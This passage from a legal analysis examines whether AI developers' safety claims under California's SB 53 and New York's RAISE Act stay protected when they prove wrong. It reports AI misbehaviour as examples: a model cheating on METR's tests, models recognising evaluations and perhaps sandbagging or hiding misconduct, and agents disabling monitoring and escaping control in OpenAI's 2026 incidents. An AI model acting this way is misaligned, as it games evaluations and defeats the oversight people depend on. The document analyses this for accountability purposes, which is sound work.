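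Where the developer puts its caveats also matters. In *Omnicare*, the Court expected investors to read an opinion together with the surrounding text, including hedges and disclaimers. But system cards can be long, and an official or a journalist may read only the summary. A developer takes a risk if it writes "the model is safe" in the summary and explains in an appendix that half the tests failed to run. It could easily put the most important caveats next to the claim.

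### "No significant uplift" and "no uplift"

Researchers use "uplift" for the extra help an AI model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance. To complete the core sequence of tasks, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus.

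Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant. The researchers then pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

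The main comparison was weak because so few people finished. Without AI, the odds of finishing were 5 to 71, a success rate of 6.6 percent. If AI had doubled those odds, the rate would have risen to 12.3 percent. The researchers calculated that even then, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

A developer that cites this trial in a system card could describe it in several ways:

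| Statement | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| "In a trial of 153 novices, those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the core sequence." | Yes |
| "A trial found no significant uplift." | Only if readers know what "significant" means in statistics |
| "AI gives novices no uplift." | No |
| "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed." | Not without the interval |

In statistics, "no significant uplift" means that the researchers couldn't confidently tell the difference from chance. A developer writing for the public should know that many readers will take the phrase in its ordinary sense, to mean that AI made no important difference. The developer could address this by adding a sentence that gives the 1.42 estimate and its interval.

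A claim of "no uplift" is much harder to defend. Hong and colleagues called the trial underpowered and warned that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. A developer that cites the paper should have read it and known about these limitations.

The trial also can't show whether a model crosses a threshold inside the interval. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model doubles a novice's chance of success. Since 2 is between 0.74 and 2.62, the developer can't use the trial to show the models stayed below the threshold. It would have a better argument if the threshold were a tenfold increase, but only for the models in the trial, which date from mid-2025. A developer that cites the trial for a newer model needs some other reason to think the newer model is no more helpful.

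Some omissions would be harmless. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons. A summary that gave the overall estimate and its interval would probably be fair without mentioning this difference, but a developer that claimed AI didn't help with any part of the work would have to mention it.

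### Choosing one figure out of three

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a different problem estimating the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

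The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the tasks didn't allow. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
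| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position published only the 11.3-hour figure to show that its model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. It would have a respectable defense, because METR normally counts cheating as failure and the developer didn't invent that rule. But readers would conclude that METR had measured the model and found it unremarkable, when METR wrote that it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Under *Omnicare*, omitting that kind of fact makes a claim misleading.

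Publishing only the 270-hour figure would exaggerate the model's ability. The middle figure is too uncertain to publish alone, since the top of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. The developer should report all three figures and explain why they differ, or leave them out and say that the measurement failed.

The developer might argue that the omission was immaterial because METR didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But METR based those conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Someone deciding how much to trust the conclusions would want to know that they didn't come from the time-horizon test.

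Where a number appears also affects whether it is a statement about catastrophic risk. A time horizon in an advertisement aimed at programmers probably isn't one, but the same number in a system card's section on whether the model could escape human control probably is.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. This is a much weaker claim than METR's belief that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. A developer can reasonably say it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold if its evidence leaves that a real possibility, but it needs evidence against that possibility to say the model is below the threshold.

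A precautionary statement is therefore hard to prove false. OpenAI's statement would have been accurate whether GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to be harmless or very dangerous.

The statement "we cannot rule out this ability" can still mislead. If a company's staff have repeatedly watched a model carry out dangerous cyberattacks, it makes a known fact sound like a remote possibility. It can also hide a lack of testing, because it is true both of a company that got mixed results from two months of tests and of one that ran no tests. Readers would probably assume that the company had tried to find out, so a company that hadn't should say so.

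Likewise, the statement "we found no evidence that the model has this ability" is true but misleading if the company stopped after asking three questions.

Classifying a model as dangerous out of caution can also create obligations. If a developer's framework requires safeguards for models classified as High, they apply even when the classification is only precautionary.

### Models that recognize tests

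A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it would in ordinary use. That is becoming harder to assume. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that realizes it is in a test might behave well for that reason alone.

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 simulated office tasks, and the model never tries to deceive anyone. Under a standard rule, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 trials, that limit is 0.3 percent.

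Now suppose the logs show that the model recognized 900 of the tasks as tests. Those 900 show how it behaves when it recognizes a test. Only the other 100 provide much evidence about ordinary use, and for 100 trials the limit is 3 percent, ten times the limit for all 1,000. Even 3 percent may be too low, because the model could have recognized some of those 100 tasks as tests without leaving any sign in the logs.

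If a developer knew about the 900 tasks, claiming a deception rate below 0.3 percent in ordinary use would be unreasonable. The developer could reasonably report that it saw no deception in 1,000 tests and that the model recognized most of them as tests.

The possibility that a model knows it is being tested weakens reassuring claims about its abilities more than alarming ones. A model that completes a difficult and dangerous task without cheating has the ability to do it, whether or not it knew about the test, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have failed on purpose.

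It also complicates comparisons between models. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A developer that advertises a drop in misbehavior as proof of safety should therefore explain why it thinks the model has improved and hasn't just become better at hiding.

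### What makes a claim reasonable

These examples suggest that a court should first ask whether the developer explained its method and its limits. The developer doesn't have to publish every prompt, and the laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. But a reader should be able to tell what the developer tested, which version of the model it used, and what the result can't show. In its advice on New York's new enforcement unit, Crowell & Moring tells companies to make sure their public claims about AI match their documented practices. Without documents to support a claim, a company will struggle to show a court that anyone had a basis for it.

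The court should also look at what the developer did with evidence against its claim. Suppose one test out of ten suggests that a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A careful developer might repeat the test, ask a chemist whether the model's answer would work, and then explain why it still considers the model safe. A developer that drops the test from its results because the other nine look better could not justify the omission if the attorney general found it.

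Outside review helps, but how much depends on its terms. METR, for example, disclosed the terms of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

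A developer in that position could fairly write that METR had evaluated its model, but not that an independent body had certified the model as safe. Both laws require large developers to summarize how far third parties were involved in their assessments, so exaggerating that involvement would be a false claim about something the company did.

Stronger outside review may be coming. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that New York has launched a center at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks. It also reports that an Illinois law will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027. Once such reviews are common, a court may ask why a developer made a confident claim without one.

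If a developer tested its model in the same way as its competitors, that is good but not conclusive evidence that its claim was reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't provide radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because radios were cheap and useful, and because an industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

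The point is even stronger for frontier AI because only a few companies build these models, so "industry practice" may mean whatever three or four competitors did last year. SB 53's findings also count against treating common practice as enough. California's Legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks a best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. A developer that falls short of those practices hasn't broken the law for that reason alone, but it will have to explain why its evidence was still good enough for its claim.

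### How courts admit expert evidence

Judges and juries will need experts to tell them whether a developer's testing was adequate. The two states have different rules on who may testify.

California Evidence Code §§ 801 and 802 allow expert opinions on matters beyond common experience if they help the court and rest on material that experts can reasonably rely on. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert's estimate of the profits a small dental implant maker had lost after a failed clinical trial. The expert had compared the company with the largest in the industry, which the judge found speculative. The court said judges must check whether an expert's reasoning supports the conclusion, but must not choose between reasonable opinions. *People v. Kelly* (1976) also requires new scientific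 techniques to be generally accepted among the relevant scientists.

New York courts apply the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that scientists in the field generally accept a new method, but acceptance isn't always enough. In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), a gas station worker claimed that benzene in gasoline had caused his leukemia. Scientists agreed that benzene could cause the disease, but New York's highest court excluded his experts because they hadn't adequately shown how much benzene he had been exposed to.

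Suppose an expert wants to testify that a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours can't escape human control. A California judge would probably ask how she got from a score on software tasks to a conclusion about escape. A New York judge might first ask whether other researchers accept time horizons as a measure of that risk. METR's doubts about the GPT-5.6 Sol figures would weaken her testimony in both courts.

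Expert testimony about what careful companies do before publishing a claim should be easier to get admitted, because the expert is describing professional practice from experience. Courts usually reserve the general-acceptance tests for new scientific methods.

These rules could hurt developers more than attorneys general. AI testing is a young field with few generally accepted methods, so a judge might exclude the scientific experts on both sides. If the developer has to prove that its claim was reasonable, it would then lack evidence it needs. But the attorney general would first need experts to prove that a technical claim was false.

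### When a claim later proves wrong

A later discovery doesn't make an earlier claim unreasonable, but a developer that repeats the claim needs current grounds for it. If researchers report a result in June that contradicts a judgment the developer made in March, the developer needs a reason to reject that result to repeat the judgment in July.

The developer's duty is less clear if it stays silent and leaves the March claim on its website. Some federal courts recognize a duty to correct in securities law. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court explained that this duty applies when a company discovers that something it believed and published was already untrue at the time. The company must then correct it within a reasonable time. The court rejected a separate duty to update a forecast when events turn out differently. The federal appeals court that covers New York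 took a broader view in *In re Time Warner* (1993), accepting that a company may have to update an opinion or projection that later events have made misleading.

Neither AI law contains a general duty to correct. Under both, a developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report, so even that correction is optional. The New York State Legislature does require large developers to renew their disclosure statements whenever the information in them changes materially, so legislators knew how to require an update.

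The gap may matter less than it seems. A large developer has to report regularly to the public and the state, so an outdated belief about risk will tend to come up again within months. If the developer repeats it after reading contrary information, the attorney general can challenge the new statement without relying on a duty to correct the old one.

### The incidents of 2026

Events at OpenAI show how quickly the circumstances behind a claim can change. The company announced the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models became harder to supervise as they became more capable.

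California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and then served the company with a subpoena. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16 under laws other than SB 53. His office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

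One allegation concerns the kind of claim that the good-faith exception might protect. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, and that it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

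If someone brought the same allegation under SB 53, it would matter a great deal whether the company "ignored" the signs or "missed" them. A company that ignored them knew its assurance was doubtful and could hardly claim good faith. If the company missed them, it may have been honest, and the dispute would be about whether a careful company would have noticed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If he could prove that, an earlier assurance of strict control would look unreasonable even if nobody at the company had noticed an escape.

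The date of each assurance would matter too. Before the first escape, OpenAI could point to the design of its test environment and the lack of known failures. After July 21, it couldn't reasonably repeat the same assurance without mentioning the attack. The company itself described the attack as evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. OpenAI could still make a narrower claim, for example that it had moved its tests to a more isolated environment, if it had done so and had checked that the new environment worked.

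A developer needs some time to investigate before it corrects a claim, because a hasty correction can also be wrong. In the meantime, it can add a dated note saying that it is investigating an incident that may affect the claim. The note would be accurate from the first day and would be good evidence of honesty if the matter reached court.

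## Can the same statement be punished under other laws?

The good-faith exception applies only to the bans on false statements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Other deception laws still apply to the same statement, and some cover mistakes that were both honest and reasonable. Several also let a court order a company to stop making a claim or repay customers, which neither AI law does.

Suppose a developer tells business customers on its website, "Our model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help." Assume this is a statement about catastrophic risk. It is also a selling point, because customers will connect the model to their own systems. A year later, the model breaks into a hospital network on its own. The developer had sincerely believed its claim. The exception would fail if the developer had tested the model for one afternoon, because the claim would be unreasonable, but it would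 probably apply if the developer had tested for two months with outside experts.

### The cumulative clauses

Section 1424 of New York's act makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other law (New York State Legislature, *Duties and obligations*, 2026). They don't relieve anyone of other duties, and they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

Section 5(c) of SB 53, as passed, has an almost identical clause. Section 5 is law but isn't part of the Business and Professions Code, so a reader who looks up only the codified provisions may miss it.

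A developer would have only a weak argument that the exception limits remedies under other laws. The developer could point out that both clauses refer to "duties and obligations", and that an exception is neither. But the exception only marks where one of the duties stops, and if that duty doesn't displace other laws, an exception to it can hardly do so.

### New York's disclosure statements

Unlike the RAISE Act's other penalties, the $1,000-a-day penalty for false information in a large developer's disclosure statement doesn't require a lawsuit. Under § 1428, set out in the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state office that administers the act imposes the penalty after notice and a hearing. The penalty is "in addition to" any other liability under the act.

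Section 1428 doesn't mention knowledge, care or good faith. A company that honestly names the wrong owner and leaves the error uncorrected for 90 days could owe $90,000. A sensible official might not start counting the days until the company learned of the mistake, but the text doesn't require that.

For now the penalty will rarely overlap with the ban on false statements about risk, because none of the items the statute lists for the disclosure statement concern risk. But the disclosure statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". If the office asked developers to confirm that they were following their frameworks, one false answer could violate both provisions, and the good-faith exception would excuse only one violation.

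### New York's law on repeated fraud

New York Executive Law § 63(12) lets the attorney general sue over "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or "persistent fraud or illegality" in business (Allen and Vacco, 2024, *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*). The statute's definition of fraud is much wider than the ordinary one and includes any deception or misrepresentation.

The attorney general used § 63(12) against the business once known as Trump University in *People v TEI* (2016), alleging that it had operated without a license and used fraudulent practices. The appeals court accepted that fraud under § 63(12) doesn't require proof that the defendant meant to deceive or that anyone relied on the falsehood. NCLA, a legal group that wants to end the law, reads it the same way, complaining in *People of New York v. Trump Amicus Win* (2025) that it covers even immaterial untruths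 told without bad intent, recklessness or negligence.

The developer's best defense may be that it made only one statement. In *State v. Mohawk Arms, Inc.* (1975), a trial court dismissed a case because the attorney general had relied on a single transaction involving a German helmet. But a claim on a website is different, because the statute defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person.

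Besides fraud, § 63(12) covers repeated "illegal acts." If the developer tested for only an afternoon, its claim violates the RAISE Act, and repeating that violation can also violate § 63(12). This matters most for smaller developers, which owe no civil penalty under the RAISE Act but might still face an injunction. If the exception applies, the claim isn't illegal under the RAISE Act, and the attorney general would have to rely on fraud instead.

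New York's highest court may narrow the attorney general's use of § 63(12). In the state's civil fraud case against Donald Trump, an appellate court threw out a $464 million penalty as excessive but left the liability findings in place. Trump's lawyers then argued that no attorney general had ever used § 63(12) against dealings between one business and a few very sophisticated counterparties, according to Law & Crime's *Why Trump is hoping that a Michael Cohen blog post will help*. Both sides had appeals pending in February, according to an order in the New York Court of Appeals' *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026), and the court does not appear to have decided them. A win for Trump on that argument would do little to help a developer that made its statement to the general public.

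### New York's consumer protection law

Governor Hochul signed a revision of New York's General Business Law § 349, which had covered only deceptive practices, on December 19, 2025. Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) describes it as the first substantial update in 45 years and explains that the attorney general can now also challenge "unfair" and "abusive" practices.

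The revision also removed a limit that would have protected many statements about AI risk. Courts had applied § 349 only to conduct aimed at consumers, so a developer could have argued that it didn't cover a technical claim to corporate customers. Since February 17, 2026, the New York State Legislature's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) has let the attorney general sue whether or not a practice is "consumer-oriented".

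Section 349 doesn't require intent. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), New York's highest court asked whether a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably. The good-faith exception depends instead on the speaker's reasonableness, so two months of careful testing could satisfy it without making the website's flat "cannot" any less misleading. Section 350, which bans false advertising, doesn't require intent either, and courts applying it also consider important facts that an advertisement leaves out.

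Section 349 applies to deceptive practices "whether or not subject to any other law of this state". It provides a complete defense for conduct that is subject to, and complies with, federal rules, but not for conduct that another New York statute exempts. The developer will normally get five business days' notice before the attorney general sues and can use that time to explain how it tested the model, but the attorney general doesn't have to accept the explanation.

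Injured people can also sue over deception under § 349 and recover their losses or $50, whichever is greater. They presumably still have to show that the practice was aimed at consumers, because the revision lifted that requirement only for the attorney general. The original bill would have let them challenge unfair and abusive practices too, according to Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025), but the final version gave that power only to the attorney general. The RAISE Act creates no private right of action, but § 1424 preserves the one in § 349.

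### California's two laws on deception

The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the state doesn't have to prove intent or even carelessness. The False Advertising Law covers an untrue or misleading statement only if the speaker knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that it was untrue or misleading.

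In the hospital example, the developer that tested for an afternoon could violate both the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law. The developer that tested for two months could still violate the Unfair Competition Law, but it should not be liable under the False Advertising Law, because reasonable care would not have revealed the truth.

Under each law, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would carry the same maximum penalty as one violation of SB 53. Courts have counted violations in ways that produce very large totals. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under these laws, whereas only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53. Private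 plaintiffs can seek an injunction or repayment if the practice cost them money or property.

The unlawful category, like the "illegal acts" route in New York, lets a plaintiff rely on a violation of another statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers rely on violations of a federal disclosure law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. A false statement that SB 53 forbids could therefore support a claim against a smaller developer, even though SB 53 itself doesn't penalize smaller developers. An exempt statement could not support a claim on this basis, because it wouldn't violate SB 53.

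These laws don't cover everything a developer might say about risk. The strongest cases will involve claims that help sell a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, partly because they addressed potential customers and described Nike's own business. A system card could fit that description, but a confidential filing with a state office or a chief executive's essay about the long-term dangers of AI would be much harder to classify as commercial speech.

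### Is the exception a safe harbor?

A developer's main defense under the Unfair Competition Law would be that the legislature already decided in SB 53 that honest and reasonable statements should not be punished. The leading case is *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Cel-Tech, a rival phone seller, sued Los Angeles Cellular for selling phones below cost to attract subscribers. A specific statute banned below-cost sales intended to injure competitors, but the trial judge found that Los Angeles Cellular had no such intent.

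The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the Legislature has placed in a safe harbor. A safe harbor exists only if another statute clearly permits the conduct or bars the lawsuit. A statute doesn't make conduct lawful merely by failing to prohibit it. The court gave the example that the statute defining robbery doesn't make murder lawful. Los Angeles Cellular didn't violate the specific ban on below-cost sales because it lacked a harmful purpose, but that alone didn't defeat the Unfair Competition Law claim.

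The good-faith exception, "This subdivision does not apply", appears only to exempt a statement from one ban. It doesn't provide that a developer "may" make the statement or that nobody can sue over it. By contrast, SB 53 expressly provides that a developer "may make redactions", so *Cel-Tech* would be a serious obstacle to a lawsuit that challenged a proper redaction in itself.

The developer would answer that *Cel-Tech* also protects a company if the Legislature "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". Legislators considered honest mistakes when they added the exception, and it would achieve little if prosecutors could switch to another law. This argument is better than Los Angeles Cellular's, because an express exemption is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a missing element. But section 5(c) preserves existing remedies, and the Legislature would be unlikely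 to include that clause if it wanted to cut them off. The exception would still have some value, because it would protect a developer from penalties under SB 53. The *Cel-Tech* defense should therefore fail, although no court appears to have applied the test to SB 53.

A developer gets better protection from a narrower claim about what its tests found, which would still be true after the hospital attack.

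### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and a state exception can't limit it. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The commission doesn't have to prove intent.

The FTC can argue that the hospital developer's claim was false, or that the developer lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim. Good evidence is not a complete defense to the first argument. The commission developed the second in *Pfizer* (1972). How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on what happens if the claim is wrong, what better evidence would cost, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. One afternoon of testing would be a poor basis for a claim about cyberattacks, but two months with outside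 experts might be enough. The FTC would then have to argue that the claim was false.

The FTC has also treated broken promises in privacy policies as deception, so claims about complying with a safety framework are an obvious target. For a first deceptive statement, though, the FTC usually gets an order governing the company's future conduct and no civil penalty. Violating that order can lead to a very large penalty. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

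The FTC is already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A senior official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, 2026, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts.

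The official told Reuters that the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, and that METR would be among the organizations involved. METR's records could help the FTC show what a developer had learned about the weaknesses of its tests before it made a public claim. But the inquiry is about potential harm to consumers, and a buyer of an AI office assistant might not care whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The FTC would find it easier to show that a claim about AI agents breaking into computer systems affected customers' decisions.

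### Claims that reach investors

The main federal rule on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, protects honest developers better than the good-faith exception does. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that investors must prove scienter, which in that case meant an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts generally accept recklessness too, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. The developer that tested for an afternoon would probably win unless the testing was so poor that the danger of misleading people was obvious.

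The statement doesn't have to appear in a financial document. Abrams, an insurance executive who handles claims, warns that transparency reports and safety frameworks could support lawsuits if an incident reveals a gap between what a company disclosed and what its leaders knew. She compares them to the cybersecurity disclosures of SolarWinds, a software company. In 2024, a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue fraud claims over a security statement on SolarWinds's website, even though the company had written it mainly for customers. The commission dropped the case the next year, before any court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

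Abrams also expects shareholders to sue directors for failing to supervise AI risk. Such suits are hard to win because directors are usually liable only if they consciously ignored their duties. But staff complaints under SB 53's whistleblower rules could provide evidence that they did.

An initial public offering exposes an honest developer to stricter rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, makes a company liable for a materially false statement of fact in its registration statement even if the company was honest and careful. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they made a reasonable investigation, but the company can't. Sincere opinions get more protection than statements of fact, and Rule 175 protects some forecasts, but a flat claim that a model "cannot" carry out an attack is neither an opinion nor a forecast. A separate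 federal safe harbor for forward-looking statements excludes initial public offerings.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "unknown legal risks" from rogue AI agents, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. A general warning like this won't protect a company that repeats a false safety claim elsewhere in the same document.

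New York's own securities law, the Martin Act, lets the attorney general seek an injunction against fraudulent practices. Courts have read "fraudulent" broadly since *People v. Federated Radio* (1926), and in civil cases the state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

### One claim under each law

The table applies if the website's claim about cyberattacks was false, material and sincerely believed, and if it reached customers and investors. The section 11 entry applies if the company also repeated the claim as a fact in its registration statement.

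| Law | Honest but unreasonable (one afternoon of testing) | Honest and reasonable (two months with outside experts) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act bans on false statements | Violation, though only large developers owe a penalty | No violation |
| RAISE Act disclosure-statement penalty | Only if the claim is in the disclosure statement | The same |
| New York Executive Law § 63(12) | Probably a violation | Possibly a violation, as fraud without intent |
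| New York General Business Law §§ 349 and 350 | Probably a violation | Probably a violation, if the claim would mislead a reasonable person |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Violation | Probably a violation, unless a court treats the exception as a safe harbor |
| California False Advertising Law | Violation | No violation |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Violation | Possibly a violation, because the claim was false |
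| Rule 10b-5 | No violation, unless the company was reckless | No violation |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Company liable | Company liable |
| Martin Act | Probably a violation | Possibly a violation |

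## Does the exception empty the ban on false statements?

The good-faith exception doesn't empty the ban on false statements. It does little to protect a developer that misreports which tests it ran or claims more than its tests can support. The ban is much weaker against a cautiously worded judgment about a danger with no agreed measure, because a developer can choose the most flattering of several defensible methods and probably still qualify for the exception. The $1 million cap on penalties probably weakens the law more than the exception does.

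### Can almost any judgment pass as reasonable?

Two critics of SB 53 object to its lack of standards. Their complaint shows how the exception could make the ban on false statements ineffective, though neither was writing about the exception. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* points out that the act doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, require any particular test, or stop a developer from deploying a model that fails its own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes that a large company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk and still comply. Without an official testing standard, a court has no fixed benchmark for finding a developer's judgment unreasonable.

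The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators in September 2025 that researchers may have "significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They were objecting to the whistleblower rules, but a developer could use the same argument to defend its system card.

Suppose a developer has to judge whether its model gives expert-level help with growing a dangerous virus. It gives the model a written exam, asks biologists to grade the model's laboratory plans, and watches novices use the model in a laboratory. The model's exam score suggests danger, the grades are mixed, and the novices do badly. The developer relies on the novice trial and writes that in its judgment the model is below the danger threshold.

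If the system card mentions only the novice trial, readers will think the evidence pointed one way, and the developer will struggle to defend the claim as reasonable. If the card reports all three results and explains why the developer trusts the third, the exception probably applies. That seems right, because outside experts can then see the disagreement and reach their own view.

This answer works less well if the developer chooses its tests before it has any results. A company that expects novices to do badly might run only the novice trial, and would then have no contrary result to disclose. The attorney general would need an expert to testify that a careful company would have run the other tests too, and the company could probably find an expert who disagreed. Until researchers agree on how to test for a given danger, a developer has a lot of room to choose methods that favor it.

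### The developer holds the evidence

The experts whose report shaped SB 53 compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer. They wrote that AI labs "possess the most holistic information" about their models' abilities and risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the same report's warning that transparency is insufficient without independent checks.

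The exception adds less to this problem than it might seem. Even without it, the attorney general would have to prove that a statement was false, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. The exception adds a second dispute, over what the developer's staff believed and how careful they were. But the developer will probably have to prove those points, so poor records would hurt its case.

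Detecting violations is the harder task. SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, so Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the state may enforce it only in fairly egregious cases.

Whistleblowers may be more useful than SB 53's own employee protections suggest. Those protections cover only staff who work on critical safety risks, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to the government, including a misleading statement, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. A salesperson who sees an engineer's warning and then reads the opposite in a system card could therefore report the statement without first working out whether the exception applies.

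These protections have large gaps. They don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, who do much of the testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, although the employee can also sue for damages. An employee may also know, for example, that a bad result disappeared from a draft but not whether someone had a good reason to remove it.

Claims about models that a company uses only in-house are the hardest to check. California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to developers' summaries of the risks from these models to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside researchers can neither read the summaries nor use the models, so a false summary may go unnoticed unless an employee speaks up.

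### Does the exception reward ignorance?

A developer that tests less has fewer bad results in its files, and its staff can more honestly say they knew of no danger. The exception might therefore seem to give companies a reason not to look for risks.

The exception requires reasonableness as well as good faith, so a company that should have checked its statement can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the statement was false. The objection would be strong against a rule that punished only lies, such as the one in New York's 2025 bill.

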